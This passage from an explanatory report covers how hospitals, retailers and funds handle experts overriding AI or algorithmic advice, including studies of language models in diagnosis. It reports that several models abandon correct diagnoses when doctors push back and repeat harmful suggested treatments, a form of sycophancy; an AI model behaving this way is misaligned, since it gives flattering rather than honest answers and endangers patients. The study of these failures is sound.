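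5. **The radiologist gives a reason for an override.** They choose from a short list: the model lacked a relevant fact, the image was poor, the same mark looks like something else (such as calcium), or they cannot explain it. They do this before anyone else reads the scan, so a colleague's answer can't influence the reason. The last option lets the hospital keep a record of unexplained judgements, as Meehl proposed.

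6. **A second radiologist decides some cases.** If either the radiologist or the model saw a bleed but the final answer is "no bleed", a second radiologist, more senior if possible, reads the scan before the patient goes home. This reader sees the scan and the record but neither earlier answer. If the final answer is "bleed", treatment starts immediately and any second reading happens later that day, because delay could do more harm than a false alarm.

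7. **The hospital checks agreements too.** It sends a random 2% of the scans on which both agreed, about 18 in every 1,000, to the same second readers. This is the only step that can reveal a bleed that both missed. It also means that second readers cannot assume that every scan they receive is in dispute.

Together, the disagreements and random checks require at most about 93 second readings per 1,000 scans, plus any "unsure" cases. About 49 of the disputed scans will have been flagged only by the model, and only four or five of those will show a bleed. Second readers will therefore mostly confirm that there is no bleed, which could make them careless. After a few hundred disagreements, the hospital can use the recorded reasons to reduce this work. For example, if almost every flag that radiologists attributed to calcium was false, the hospital could adjust the model or stop sending those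 scans for an urgent second reading.

A bank would need a different definition of an override, because a loan decision covers the amount, interest rate and term as well as whether to lend. It might count any reversal of the model's decision and any change of more than 10% in the amount. A second officer could decide when the first wants to make a large loan that the model would reject. The bank should also bring in a second officer when the first has a personal connection to the borrower, since the Chinese lender's officers added less value on loans to people from their own home towns.

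## How should the model behave when the expert disagrees with it?

In the designs described so far, the model gives an answer and the expert decides what to do with it. A chatbot can also change its answer. When a doctor types an objection, the model may reply that the doctor is right. If the model agrees with every objection, its agreement is no evidence of who was right, even though it looks to the doctor like a second opinion confirming their own.

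Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are correct. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a less visible effect they call content steering. It occurs when a doctor shares a list of possible diagnoses and asks for the model's own analysis, and the model presents as its own conclusions some diagnoses it would not have produced alone. The doctor would notice a reply of "you're right" but may not notice that the model is repeating their own ideas, and could mistake the overlap for independent confirmation.

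### When the model sees the expert's reasoning

Lopez and colleagues tested this on 61 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine. They used eight models at various reasoning settings, which made 21 configurations. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- The model saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's recommended next steps.
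- It saw the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor. Even so, its list included at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 94% of runs after it had seen the expert's reasoning, up from 66% before.

Expert reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The share fell by 29.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but did not fall for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

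These averages don't show that good reasoning helps more than bad reasoning harms, because the expert's list included the answer and the misleading list left it out.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o the notes that real physicians had written in the earlier trial by Everett and colleagues. On one case, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs when working alone, but in 2% after reading the notes of nine physicians who had missed it. On three other cases, notes that missed the diagnosis made no difference, so the danger may lie mainly in cases where the model's own answer is less secure.

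Models also repeated harmful advice. In a case of pernicious anaemia, in which the body cannot absorb vitamin B12, the misleading next steps included sending the patient home with iron tablets. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could do. Of the steps they thought could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting.

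### When the expert argues back

In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the model choose one diagnosis and then challenged its choice. They used only conversations in which the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list. The doctor argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the pernicious anaemia case, for example, the doctor proposed a different anaemia, in which antibodies destroy red blood cells, and gave five reasons based on the patient's results.

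The researchers measured how often the model accepted a correct argument (corrigibility) and how often it resisted a wrong one (resilience). These are the same rates as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, except that the model receives the advice.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that the doctor and the model were equally likely to be right before the argument.

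| Model | Gave way when the doctor was right | Gave way when the doctor was wrong | Chance the doctor is right if the model gives way | Chance the doctor is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% | 44% |
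| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% | 49% |

When a doctor disagreed with GPT-4o, it kept its answer in only 3% of the runs where it was right, so the doctor learns almost nothing when it changes its answer to agree. If it does keep its answer, the doctor should take that very seriously. Meta's Llama 3.3 was even more compliant.

GPT-5 with extended reasoning is nearly the opposite. It rarely gives way, so when it does agree with the doctor, that is good evidence that the doctor is right, but its refusal is only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong. Lopez and colleagues call models that rarely give way "dogmatic" and those that readily do "conformist".

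Extended reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis when a doctor disagreed, but no better at telling good arguments from bad. If the doctor is right in half of the disputes, GPT-5 without reasoning ends up with the correct diagnosis 70% of the time, compared with 60% with extended reasoning. At these rates, the version with extended reasoning does better only if the model's initial diagnosis is right in more than about 60% of disputes.

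In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than a weak one. But GPT-4o still abandoned a correct answer 78.5% of the time for a diagnosis that no expert would have considered.

The doctor's reasons for disagreeing had mixed effects. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 46% of runs when the doctor gave reasons for an alternative and 17% when the doctor only asserted it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving way in 43% of runs with reasons and 74% without. The researchers suggest, though they did not test this, that Sonnet may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement but examine stated reasons more critically.

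Real disputes may go differently. The doctor's arguments in this experiment were short and polished, and the models were more likely to start out wrong on hard cases, which could affect how readily they changed their answers. Developers have since released newer models, which may also behave differently. An organisation can run the same test on its own cases by challenging some of the model's correct answers and some of its wrong ones, then measuring how often it changes each kind. Staff need both rates to know how much weight to give the model's agreement.

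### Getting a more independent answer

A hospital can't always get the model's answer before showing it the doctor's, because the doctor's opinion may already be in the patient's notes. Lopez and colleagues therefore tried changing the instructions for three models. In one version, they prefaced the doctor's reasoning with a statement that the doctor was not confident and might have made errors. In another, they told the model it was working with an inexperienced, mistake-prone clinician. A third combined the two.

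GPT-5 without reasoning had listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs, but misleading reasoning reduced this to 65.1%. All three versions eliminated this loss and the smaller one in Gemini 3 Flash. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 73% of runs despite the misleading reasoning, slightly more than the 70.5% it achieved alone. The models still benefited from good expert reasoning as much as before.

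The statement expressed doubt, asked the model for an unbiased analysis, and told it not to let the doctor's reasoning affect its conclusions, so the experiment can't show which part helped. A hospital could add such a statement automatically, but asking for an independent analysis would be more honest than describing a confident consultant as unsure.

The new instructions also reduced the share of moderately harmful steps that the three models repeated in more than half of their runs, from 24% to about 1%. The share of potentially fatal steps that a model repeated at least once fell less, from 30% to 24% on average, and one version of the new instructions increased it for GPT-5.

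Another remedy is to run the model many times on the same case and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%. It kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps and discarded about 20%; the models never repeated the rest. The method won't help much when a model copies the same harmful step in most of its runs, as GPT-4o did with 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

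Lopez and colleagues report how the new instructions performed when the model read the doctor's reasoning at the start, but not when the doctor argued back. A model that treats the doctor as probably wrong might resist bad arguments better but also reject good ones. Until someone tests this, a doctor who wants an independent view during an argument would do better to open a new conversation and give the model the case without either side's conclusion.

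### How models weigh experts against algorithms

A model may also have to choose between an expert's opinion and the output of another program, for example when a patient's file contains both a radiologist's report and a computed risk score. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models favour one over the other.

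Eight models from mid-2024 first rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The tasks ranged from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

The second test adapted the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The model received ten past predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes, then bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. An unbiased model would therefore have bet on the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on it 70% of the time. When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm in an estimated 68% of trials,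 and the larger ones in about 26%.

The models favoured humans in their ratings but algorithms in their bets. The labels seem to have caused the bias in the bets, because the models showed no consistent preference when both predictors were labelled algorithms.

Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average ratings were now nearly equal, although every model rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. The newer models were much better at betting on the more accurate predictor. Their bets still seemed to favour algorithms slightly, but that could be chance. The ratings now favoured algorithms slightly more than the bets did, reversing the earlier pattern.

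An organisation therefore has to test how a model treats expert opinion rather than ask the model about it. One test is to submit the same case twice, attributing a finding to a radiologist the first time and to a program the second, and check whether the answer changes. Because the bias shifted so much in about 18 months, the organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

### What developers ask of their models

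Developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. Several of its instructions apply directly to a dispute with an expert:

- **Honesty about disagreement.** Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Giving a deliberately vague answer to placate someone counts as a breach of honesty.
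- **Calibrated confidence.** Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. A calibrated model is right in about 70% of the cases where it gives a 70% chance.
- **No manipulation.** Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.
- **Respect for the user's decision.** If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

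The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructed models not to be sycophantic, to express uncertainty where it matters, and not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own. They allowed a model to push back politely against a request that seemed to harm the user's interests, provided it respected the user's final decision.

These documents describe aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them. Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of the first, giving up a correct diagnosis in 74% of runs when a doctor simply asserted a different one. That model dates from September 2025, so the result does not show how closely newer Claude models follow the constitution.

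### Holding a position while leaving the decision to the expert

The instructions to be honest about disagreement and to respect the user's decision mostly stop conflicting if the model treats its answer and the decision as separate matters. It can tell a doctor that it still thinks the scan shows a bleed, and then help write the report the doctor has decided on. Continuing to insist would put pressure on the doctor, who has to decide, and backing down would withhold a warning that may be correct.

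The model should also take the expert's opinion into account, because a competent expert's disagreement is evidence that the model is wrong. The earlier example of 1,000 cases, with a 90% accurate model and an 80% accurate expert, shows how much the model's confidence should fall.

| What the model knows about the expert's view | Chance that the model is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% |
| The expert disagrees | 69% |
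| The expert disagrees and feels very sure | 60% |
| The expert disagrees and names a relevant fact that the model lacked | 22% |

When the expert disagrees, the model should lower its confidence but keep its answer. Still claiming 90% would be overconfident, and switching to the expert's side would be sycophantic. If the expert repeats the same objection, the model's confidence should not change, because repetition adds no information. Only the missing fact justifies changing the answer. The last two figures depend on the example's invented rates, so an organisation would need to use its own records.

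If the model lowers its confidence because the expert disagrees, an expert who hears only the lower figure may think the case itself is doubtful, and so count their own opinion twice. The model can avoid this by giving both figures: 90% from the case alone, and 69% after allowing for the expert's disagreement.

Stated figures like these are useful only if they are calibrated. In the quiz matches studied by Gor and colleagues, the AI's confidence barely helped to settle disputes. If shadow running shows that a model's figures are unreliable, the organisation should instruct the model to omit them and show its record in similar disputes instead.

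A model that holds its position may talk an expert out of a correct answer. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that arguments written by language models are persuasive, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. The model can also keep arguing indefinitely. It is therefore reasonable for it to state its disagreement once, give the reason, and then answer questions. It should raise the matter again only if new information arrives, or if the expert is about to do something dangerous and seems to have missed the warning.

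Respecting the user's decision is also easier to justify when the user bears the consequences. A programmer who chooses a clumsy fix has to work with it, but a doctor's mistake harms a patient. Under the constitution, this respect is limited to matters within the user's own life and purview, and Claude should separately weigh harm to third parties. Treatment is within a doctor's purview, but the patient has a strong interest in someone checking a dangerous decision.

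The model still should not take over, because it may be wrong and often lacks facts that the doctor can see. If the possible harm is serious, it can recommend a second reader and explain why the matter is urgent. It should not write its own diagnosis into the report without telling the doctor, or exaggerate the risk to persuade them, since both would be deceptive. If such disputes already go to a second reader, as in the design for head scans, a patient's safety does not depend on whether the model persuades the doctor.

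### A sample exchange

Suppose a model has flagged a small bright spot on a head scan as a possible bleed. The radiologist types that it is only calcium and asks the model to draft a normal report. A good reply would be:

> I still think a small bleed is more likely than calcium. I'd put the chance of a bleed at about 85% from the scan alone, and about 65% given that you read it differently. The spot measures around 60 Hounsfield units, which fits fresh blood, while calcium is usually above 100. I could be wrong, because very small calcium deposits can measure below their true density. I don't have any earlier scans, but if one shows the same spot, I'd change my answer to calcium. The decision is yours, and I can draft the normal report now, but I'd suggest checking for an earlier scan or asking a colleague to look first.

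Hounsfield units measure density on this kind of scan, so the radiologist can check the model's main reason directly. The radiologist also learns from the reply which missing fact would settle the matter.

If the radiologist finds a scan from two years ago with the same spot, the model should say that this changes its answer, because a fresh bleed would not appear on the older scan. If the radiologist replies only that they have read thousands of these scans, the model has no new fact about this patient. It should keep its answer, draft the report as asked, and record its disagreement for the second reader.

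## How do organisations get doubtful staff to use a model?

A model's advice can help only if experts open it. In the emergency department trial described earlier, doctors' use of SHAKED fell by more than half in four weeks, although its advice was nearly always appropriate. The trial appeared in Nature Medicine, and Yesil's summary also reports patient results. One of two parallel emergency units had the tool, and the researchers tracked 1,138 patients across both. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in each unit. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

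SHAKED's developers say it cut the time needed to admit patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes (Ynetnews, *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, 2026). These benefits are larger than those in the trial, but the figures may cover other months and other parts of the visit, so they don't strictly contradict it. The trial deserves more weight because it compared two units over the same weeks.

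Low use may explain why patients' stays were no shorter. But the advice may also have been appropriate and added little to what doctors already knew. If so, making them open the tool more often would only waste their time.

Use can also decline without night shifts or tired doctors. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants set prices in repeated markets and could let an algorithm set them instead. More participants adopted the algorithm when they could override its prices, as in the earlier experiments with adjustable forecasts, but adoption declined over time whether or not they could override it. A hospital or company that measures use only in the first month will probably overestimate later use.

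High use doesn't prove that a tool is good, either. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluated AIFYA, an AI adviser for newborn care, at four facilities in rural Kenya. Staff used it in 550 cases, and 92% of users found it useful. Independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct, which leaves about one in ten wrong. The paper attributes the high uptake partly to personal coaching and partly to software that works offline, but the evaluation cannot separate their effects. With so many willing users, the more urgent question is how often they follow incorrect recommendations.

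### Zara's price recommendations

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, had unusually good evidence that its model for setting clearance prices was worth using. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the model raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Each week it forecast demand and recommended the prices that should bring in the most revenue. Managers made the final decision, but Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly because their pay rose with revenue.

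In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied Zara's introduction of the system in other countries. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries run by franchises. When managers did not follow a recommendation, they usually set a lower price.

The managers seem to have kept using an old rule of thumb, which was to cut a price if the stock would not sell out before the sale ended. They worked that out as follows:

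weeks until the stock runs out = items left ÷ items sold per week

This rule clears the stock but can bring in less money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At €40 it would sell 70 and take €2,800, and at €25 it would sell all 100 and take €2,500. The system would recommend €40, but a manager who dislikes leftover stock would choose €25. In the winter 2010 data, each extra week the stock would last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point. Zara had also copied the system's screen from its old reports, so it displayed stock and speed of sales prominently.

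Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue so far, as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. This did not measurably change how often they followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year for comparison.

To estimate the effect of each change, the researchers compared the two kinds of country:

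effect = change in franchise countries − change in own-store countries

After the second change, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points more than the share in own-store countries. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a general shift in demand. The comparison would understate the display's effect if the new display also influenced the own-store managers, who had helped to design it. But Zara introduced the display everywhere at once, so something else that affected only the franchises could have caused the rise.

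The share rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this convergence is probably chance, because managers with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

Zara's revenue measure also improved between 2010 and 2013, but many other things could have affected it in those three years. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations on average. The researchers treat the system's prices as the best available on average and did not calculate whether particular overrides made or lost money. Other retailers have run experiments that measure this.

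### What overrides did to profit

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with an American chain that sells replacement car parts. An algorithm chose slow-selling products to remove from each store, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how the researchers had the company honour the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

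Stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overrides lowered profit overall because most car parts are well established or in decline, and the algorithm did better on those. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask the manufacturer how many of them car dealerships have been ordering.

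Instructing staff to follow the algorithm would therefore have raised total profit but reduced the profit from new products as a group. Allowing overrides only for new products should do better than allowing all overrides or none, though the experiment did not test this.

In a later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let buyers at a spare-parts chain correct the demand forecast that goes into the stocking algorithm, rather than the algorithm's output. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than under automation with no human input. The two experiments tested different decisions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the benefit of this change. But the arrangement makes sense, because a buyer who has heard that demand is rising can raise the forecast, and the algorithm can still work out how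 many parts each store should hold.

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts, and category managers can override it to increase them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these overrides. The researchers, most of whom worked for Zalando, first ranked the overrides by the difference between the profit margin they expected at the manager's price and the margin they expected at the algorithm's price.

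The first experiment covered the lower-ranked half, about 32,900 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random share of them for 15 days. Revenue on the affected products fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage rise in profit was probably so large because the products had been earning so little at the managers' prices. One cause was that managers had to choose the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it.

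The second experiment covered the whole range in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of rank. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%. Profit did not clearly change on average, but blocking the higher-ranked half of the overrides reduced it.

Both experiments were short. Clothes that don't sell at a higher price in January may need a bigger discount in March, and two weeks of profit might not include that cost. The ranking relied on the company's forecasts, so it could rank a manager's override low even if the manager had spotted a trend that the forecasts missed. Using such a ranking to choose which overrides to review would be safer than automatically blocking the low-ranked ones.

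### Pressure and personal records at Norges Bank

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, pressured its staff much more openly. In *Inside NBIM’s AI playbook to hone investment edge* (2025), portfolio manager Thomas Larsen recalls chief executive Nicolai Tangen telling a staff meeting that the AI ship was sailing and they should "get on board or find a new place to work".

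By April 2026 about half of the fund's 700 employees were writing their own AI tools with Anthropic's Claude, according to Cyprus Mail. They used the tools to check 7,000 companies for risks, prepare for meetings and rehearse contract negotiations. People still made the investment decisions, because the tools made errors. The one exception Tangen gave was using AI to analyse when to trade, which lowers transaction costs. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expected to let AI agents make limited decisions later, with staff monitoring them.

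The pressure at Norges Bank was to use AI, which is less risky than pressure to agree with it, because an employee can use AI every day and still reject much of what it suggests. But a threat to people's jobs may make them reluctant to report that a tool is bad, and none of these accounts shows whether that happened.

Tangen, the executive who championed the programme, says the fund has spent millions of kroner on AI and gained billions, but he did not give exact figures or say over what period. His estimate also can't show how much the ultimatum contributed, since staff who write their own tools might have adopted them anyway.

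The fund also shows portfolio managers their own record. Before placing an order, they run it through a simulator that displays how often their past trades of that type succeeded or failed. Tangen told London Business School that managers now hold their good investments longer and sell the bad ones sooner. Larsen describes a related scoring system that encourages people who time their trades well to "swing bigger" and those whose trading tends to lose money to swing smaller. When the fund showed such analysis to ten outside managers, all ten asked for time with the team that built it.

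Their interest suggests that professionals will listen to evidence about themselves, which general claims about a model's accuracy don't provide. This doesn't show that their returns improved. The fund was also using sports psychologists and encouraging longer investments, so the simulator may not have caused the change Tangen describes.

Experiments elsewhere give the idea some support. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, researchers built a model of each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer and showed them its price while they prepared a quote. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than in a control group. Each model was based only on the salesperson's own pricing, so the gain probably came from making them more consistent. Further analysis suggested that salespeople still did better than their models on unusual or complex quotes. The display at Zara also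 began to work once managers could see their own earlier result.

A personal record has to include enough decisions to show how skilled someone is. A portfolio manager can learn almost nothing about their skill from six trades of one type, four of them successful. The record should also show how the model would have done on the same decisions, or it can't help anyone decide when to follow the model.

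Tangen advises other chief executives not to set targets for job cuts when they introduce AI, because these create resistance. Tangen expects the fund's own headcount to stay at about 700. The advice is plausible, though no study here compared firms with and without such targets. Larsen worries that new staff have fewer chances to learn from their own mistakes, because the fund now gives AI the tasks Larsen did as a junior analyst 12 years ago. If they never develop their own judgement, the fund will eventually have fewer people able to tell when the AI is wrong.

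### Why an acceptance target rewards over-reliance

A manager who wants staff to use a model may set a target for how many of its recommendations they accept. This figure is easy to collect, but it rises both when doubtful staff change their minds and when they stop checking the recommendations.

In the example of 1,000 cases, an expert who picks the right side in every dispute accepts the model's answer in the 900 cases where it is right and the 20 where both the expert and the model are wrong, or 92% of the time. If the manager demands 95% acceptance, the expert can reach the target only by accepting 30 recommendations that they know to be wrong.

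| What the expert does | Recommendations accepted | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right side in every dispute | 92% | 980 |
| Accepts 30 more, all wrong, to meet the target | 95% | 950 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 900 |

The worst performer in the table has the highest acceptance rate. Still, real experts are sometimes wrong when they disagree with the model, and a target for acceptance can improve their results as long as the model is better than they are. The expert who made 848 correct decisions in an earlier example would make 900 by accepting every recommendation. But if the manager believes that staff cannot improve on the model, it would be cheaper to let the model decide than to pay staff to accept its recommendations.

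The target does more damage if the model gets worse. In the earlier example of a model that goes out of date, its accuracy drops to 75% while the expert's stays at 80%. An expert who settled every dispute correctly would then accept 80% of recommendations and make 950 correct decisions. To meet a 95% target, they would have to accept another 150 wrong recommendations, which would leave 800 correct decisions, no better than without the model. The manager would see no warning in the acceptance rate, because it would still be on target.

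None of these field studies tested an acceptance target, so this argument rests on arithmetic. The closest real case is Zalando's second experiment, which in effect forced acceptance up to 100% and did not increase profit. A minimum number of overrides would have the opposite flaw, since staff could meet it by rejecting good advice.

An acceptance rate can still help an organisation decide when to ask staff about a model. When doctors' use of SHAKED fell by more than half, the hospital had a reason to ask them why. If their answers affected their bonuses, they would have less reason to be honest.

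### Paying for results

Paying experts for good results is better than paying them for agreeing with the model, because they then gain nothing by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. But it may not be enough, since pay doesn't help people work out which choice is better. Zara's managers already earned more when revenue rose, yet many kept cutting prices to clear stock, perhaps because they believed this would raise revenue.

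Results can also depend on luck. A loan officer may approve a sound business that fails after a flood, and a bonus based on ten loans would penalise the officer for that failure. Pooling results over many decisions, or over a team, reduces this problem. Staff may still avoid difficult cases that could lower their score, but an employer can reduce that temptation by assigning cases at random or adjusting scores for difficulty.

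Other people's incentives can influence an expert too. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers at a car-parts retailer who decided what to stock in both company-owned and independently owned stores. They overrode the model about equally often for each, but only 7% of their overrides for company stores reduced the recommended stock, compared with 37% for independent stores. The managers tended to give way to the independent owners, who they said were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. Many of the parts the managers left out would probably have sold.

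Training those managers to trust the model would not have changed what the owners wanted. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that a store pays for a part only after a customer buys it. The owner would then lose less when a part doesn't sell, and would have less reason to press the manager to override the model.

### Override logs that cover both kinds of mistake

An organisation that pays or coaches people according to their decisions needs a record of those decisions. *Against Your Better Judgment?* surveyed 149 forecasters and studied four organisations in depth. It recommends that managers justify their changes to a forecast in writing and that the organisation later check whether the changes helped.

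The log should include recommendations that staff accepted. In the car-parts study from FM magazine, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have in 38% of decisions, and accepted a recommendation they could have improved in about 10%. Reviewing only the overrides would have missed the second kind of mistake and taught staff that agreeing with the model was safe.

Sorting the entries can show which overrides deserve more scrutiny. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments improved the forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. A company with the same pattern could ask staff for stronger evidence to raise a forecast than to lower one.

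A company can score both the model's forecast and the person's, because it eventually learns how many items customers wanted. A price or a stocking decision is harder to judge, because nobody sees what the other choice would have earned. The car-parts chain solved this by honouring overrides in some stores and ignoring them in others. A hospital can't ethically ignore a doctor's override to see what happens to the patient, so it has to rely on later tests or a second reader who hasn't seen the model's answer or the doctor's.

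Whoever reviews the log should be willing to change the model as well as coach the staff. If buyers are repeatedly right to overrule it on new products, the company should add their knowledge to the forecast, as Kesavan and colleagues did, instead of coaching them to accept more of its recommendations.

### Google's move from advice to control

Sometimes staff doubt that a tool is worth the work, even if they accept that its advice is good. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that recommendations from its AI system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a test at a working data centre. The operators who checked and carried out the recommendations found them useful and learned, for example, to spread the cooling load across more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found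 the work took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without it.

Google responded by letting the AI control the cooling directly, within limits. The process has four steps:

1. Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors and predicts how much energy different settings would use.
2. It discards settings whose effects it is unsure about and any that break safety limits written by the operators.
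3. It sends the best remaining settings to the data centre, where a separate local system checks them against its own limits before applying them.
4. If the AI breaks a limit, the cooling switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also turn the AI off at any time and go back to the usual rules.

At first Google kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Savings were 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, an increase Gamble and Gao attribute to the growing amount of data. These are Google's own figures, and they are not directly comparable with the 40% from the 2016 test, which measured a different system over a shorter time.

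The operators explained what was wrong with the first version and wrote the limits for the second. Zara's own-store managers also helped to improve their system, and they followed it more often than franchise managers did. However, Zara required them to use it, and they worked together at its headquarters, so their involvement may not be the reason. No study here randomly chose which staff helped to test a model. Involving doubtful experts still makes practical sense, because they are well placed to suggest cases that the model might get wrong, and they will find it harder to dismiss the results of shadow running if they helped to choose the cases.

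A model's authority is also easier to extend step by step in cooling than in most fields. Sensors show the effect of a change quickly, and operators can usually reverse it and fall back on the old rules. A bail court waits months to learn whether a release was a mistake, and an investment fund may wait years. Each extension in those fields needs a much longer trial, which is a good reason for Norges Bank to move slowly.

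An organisation should also be ready to take authority back from the model, as the Chinese lender described earlier did when it brought back its loan officers. The lender could do this only because it could still find people who knew how to assess a borrower.

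## Who is blamed when the expert follows or overrules the model?

Experts may be afraid to overrule a model even when their organisation gives them full authority to do so. If they could be sued for wrongly overruling the model but would face only an awkward meeting for wrongly following it, following is safer for them, even when overruling would be better for the patient.

In the 1,000-case example, an expert needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.25 to overrule the model if both mistakes are equally harmful. An expert worried about being sued will also count the harm to their own career. If that makes wrongly overruling the model four times as harmful as wrongly following it, the threshold rises to 9. A specific fact that the model lacked has a ratio of only 8, so the expert would follow the model, even though experts who can name such a fact are right 78% of the time.

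### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how the public judges a radiologist who missed something an AI had found. Their paper, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, appeared in NEJM AI. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 American adults read about a patient or family suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer.

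The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Many jurors blame a radiologist for a missed bleed whether or not an AI found it, so the flag accounts for only part of the 72.9%. But *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,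 study finds* (Brown University, 2025) warns that a miss could be worse for a radiologist who had AI than for one who didn't.

According to the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists who missed an abnormality gained little protection from blame when the AI had missed it too. But they risk extra blame if they reject a correct flag from the AI.

Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. In Geneva, when the model flagged a scan that the resident thought was clear, the flag was false about 94 times out of 100. Patients have no reason to sue over those false flags, so a jury would hear only cases from the other six, in which ignoring the flag looks careless.

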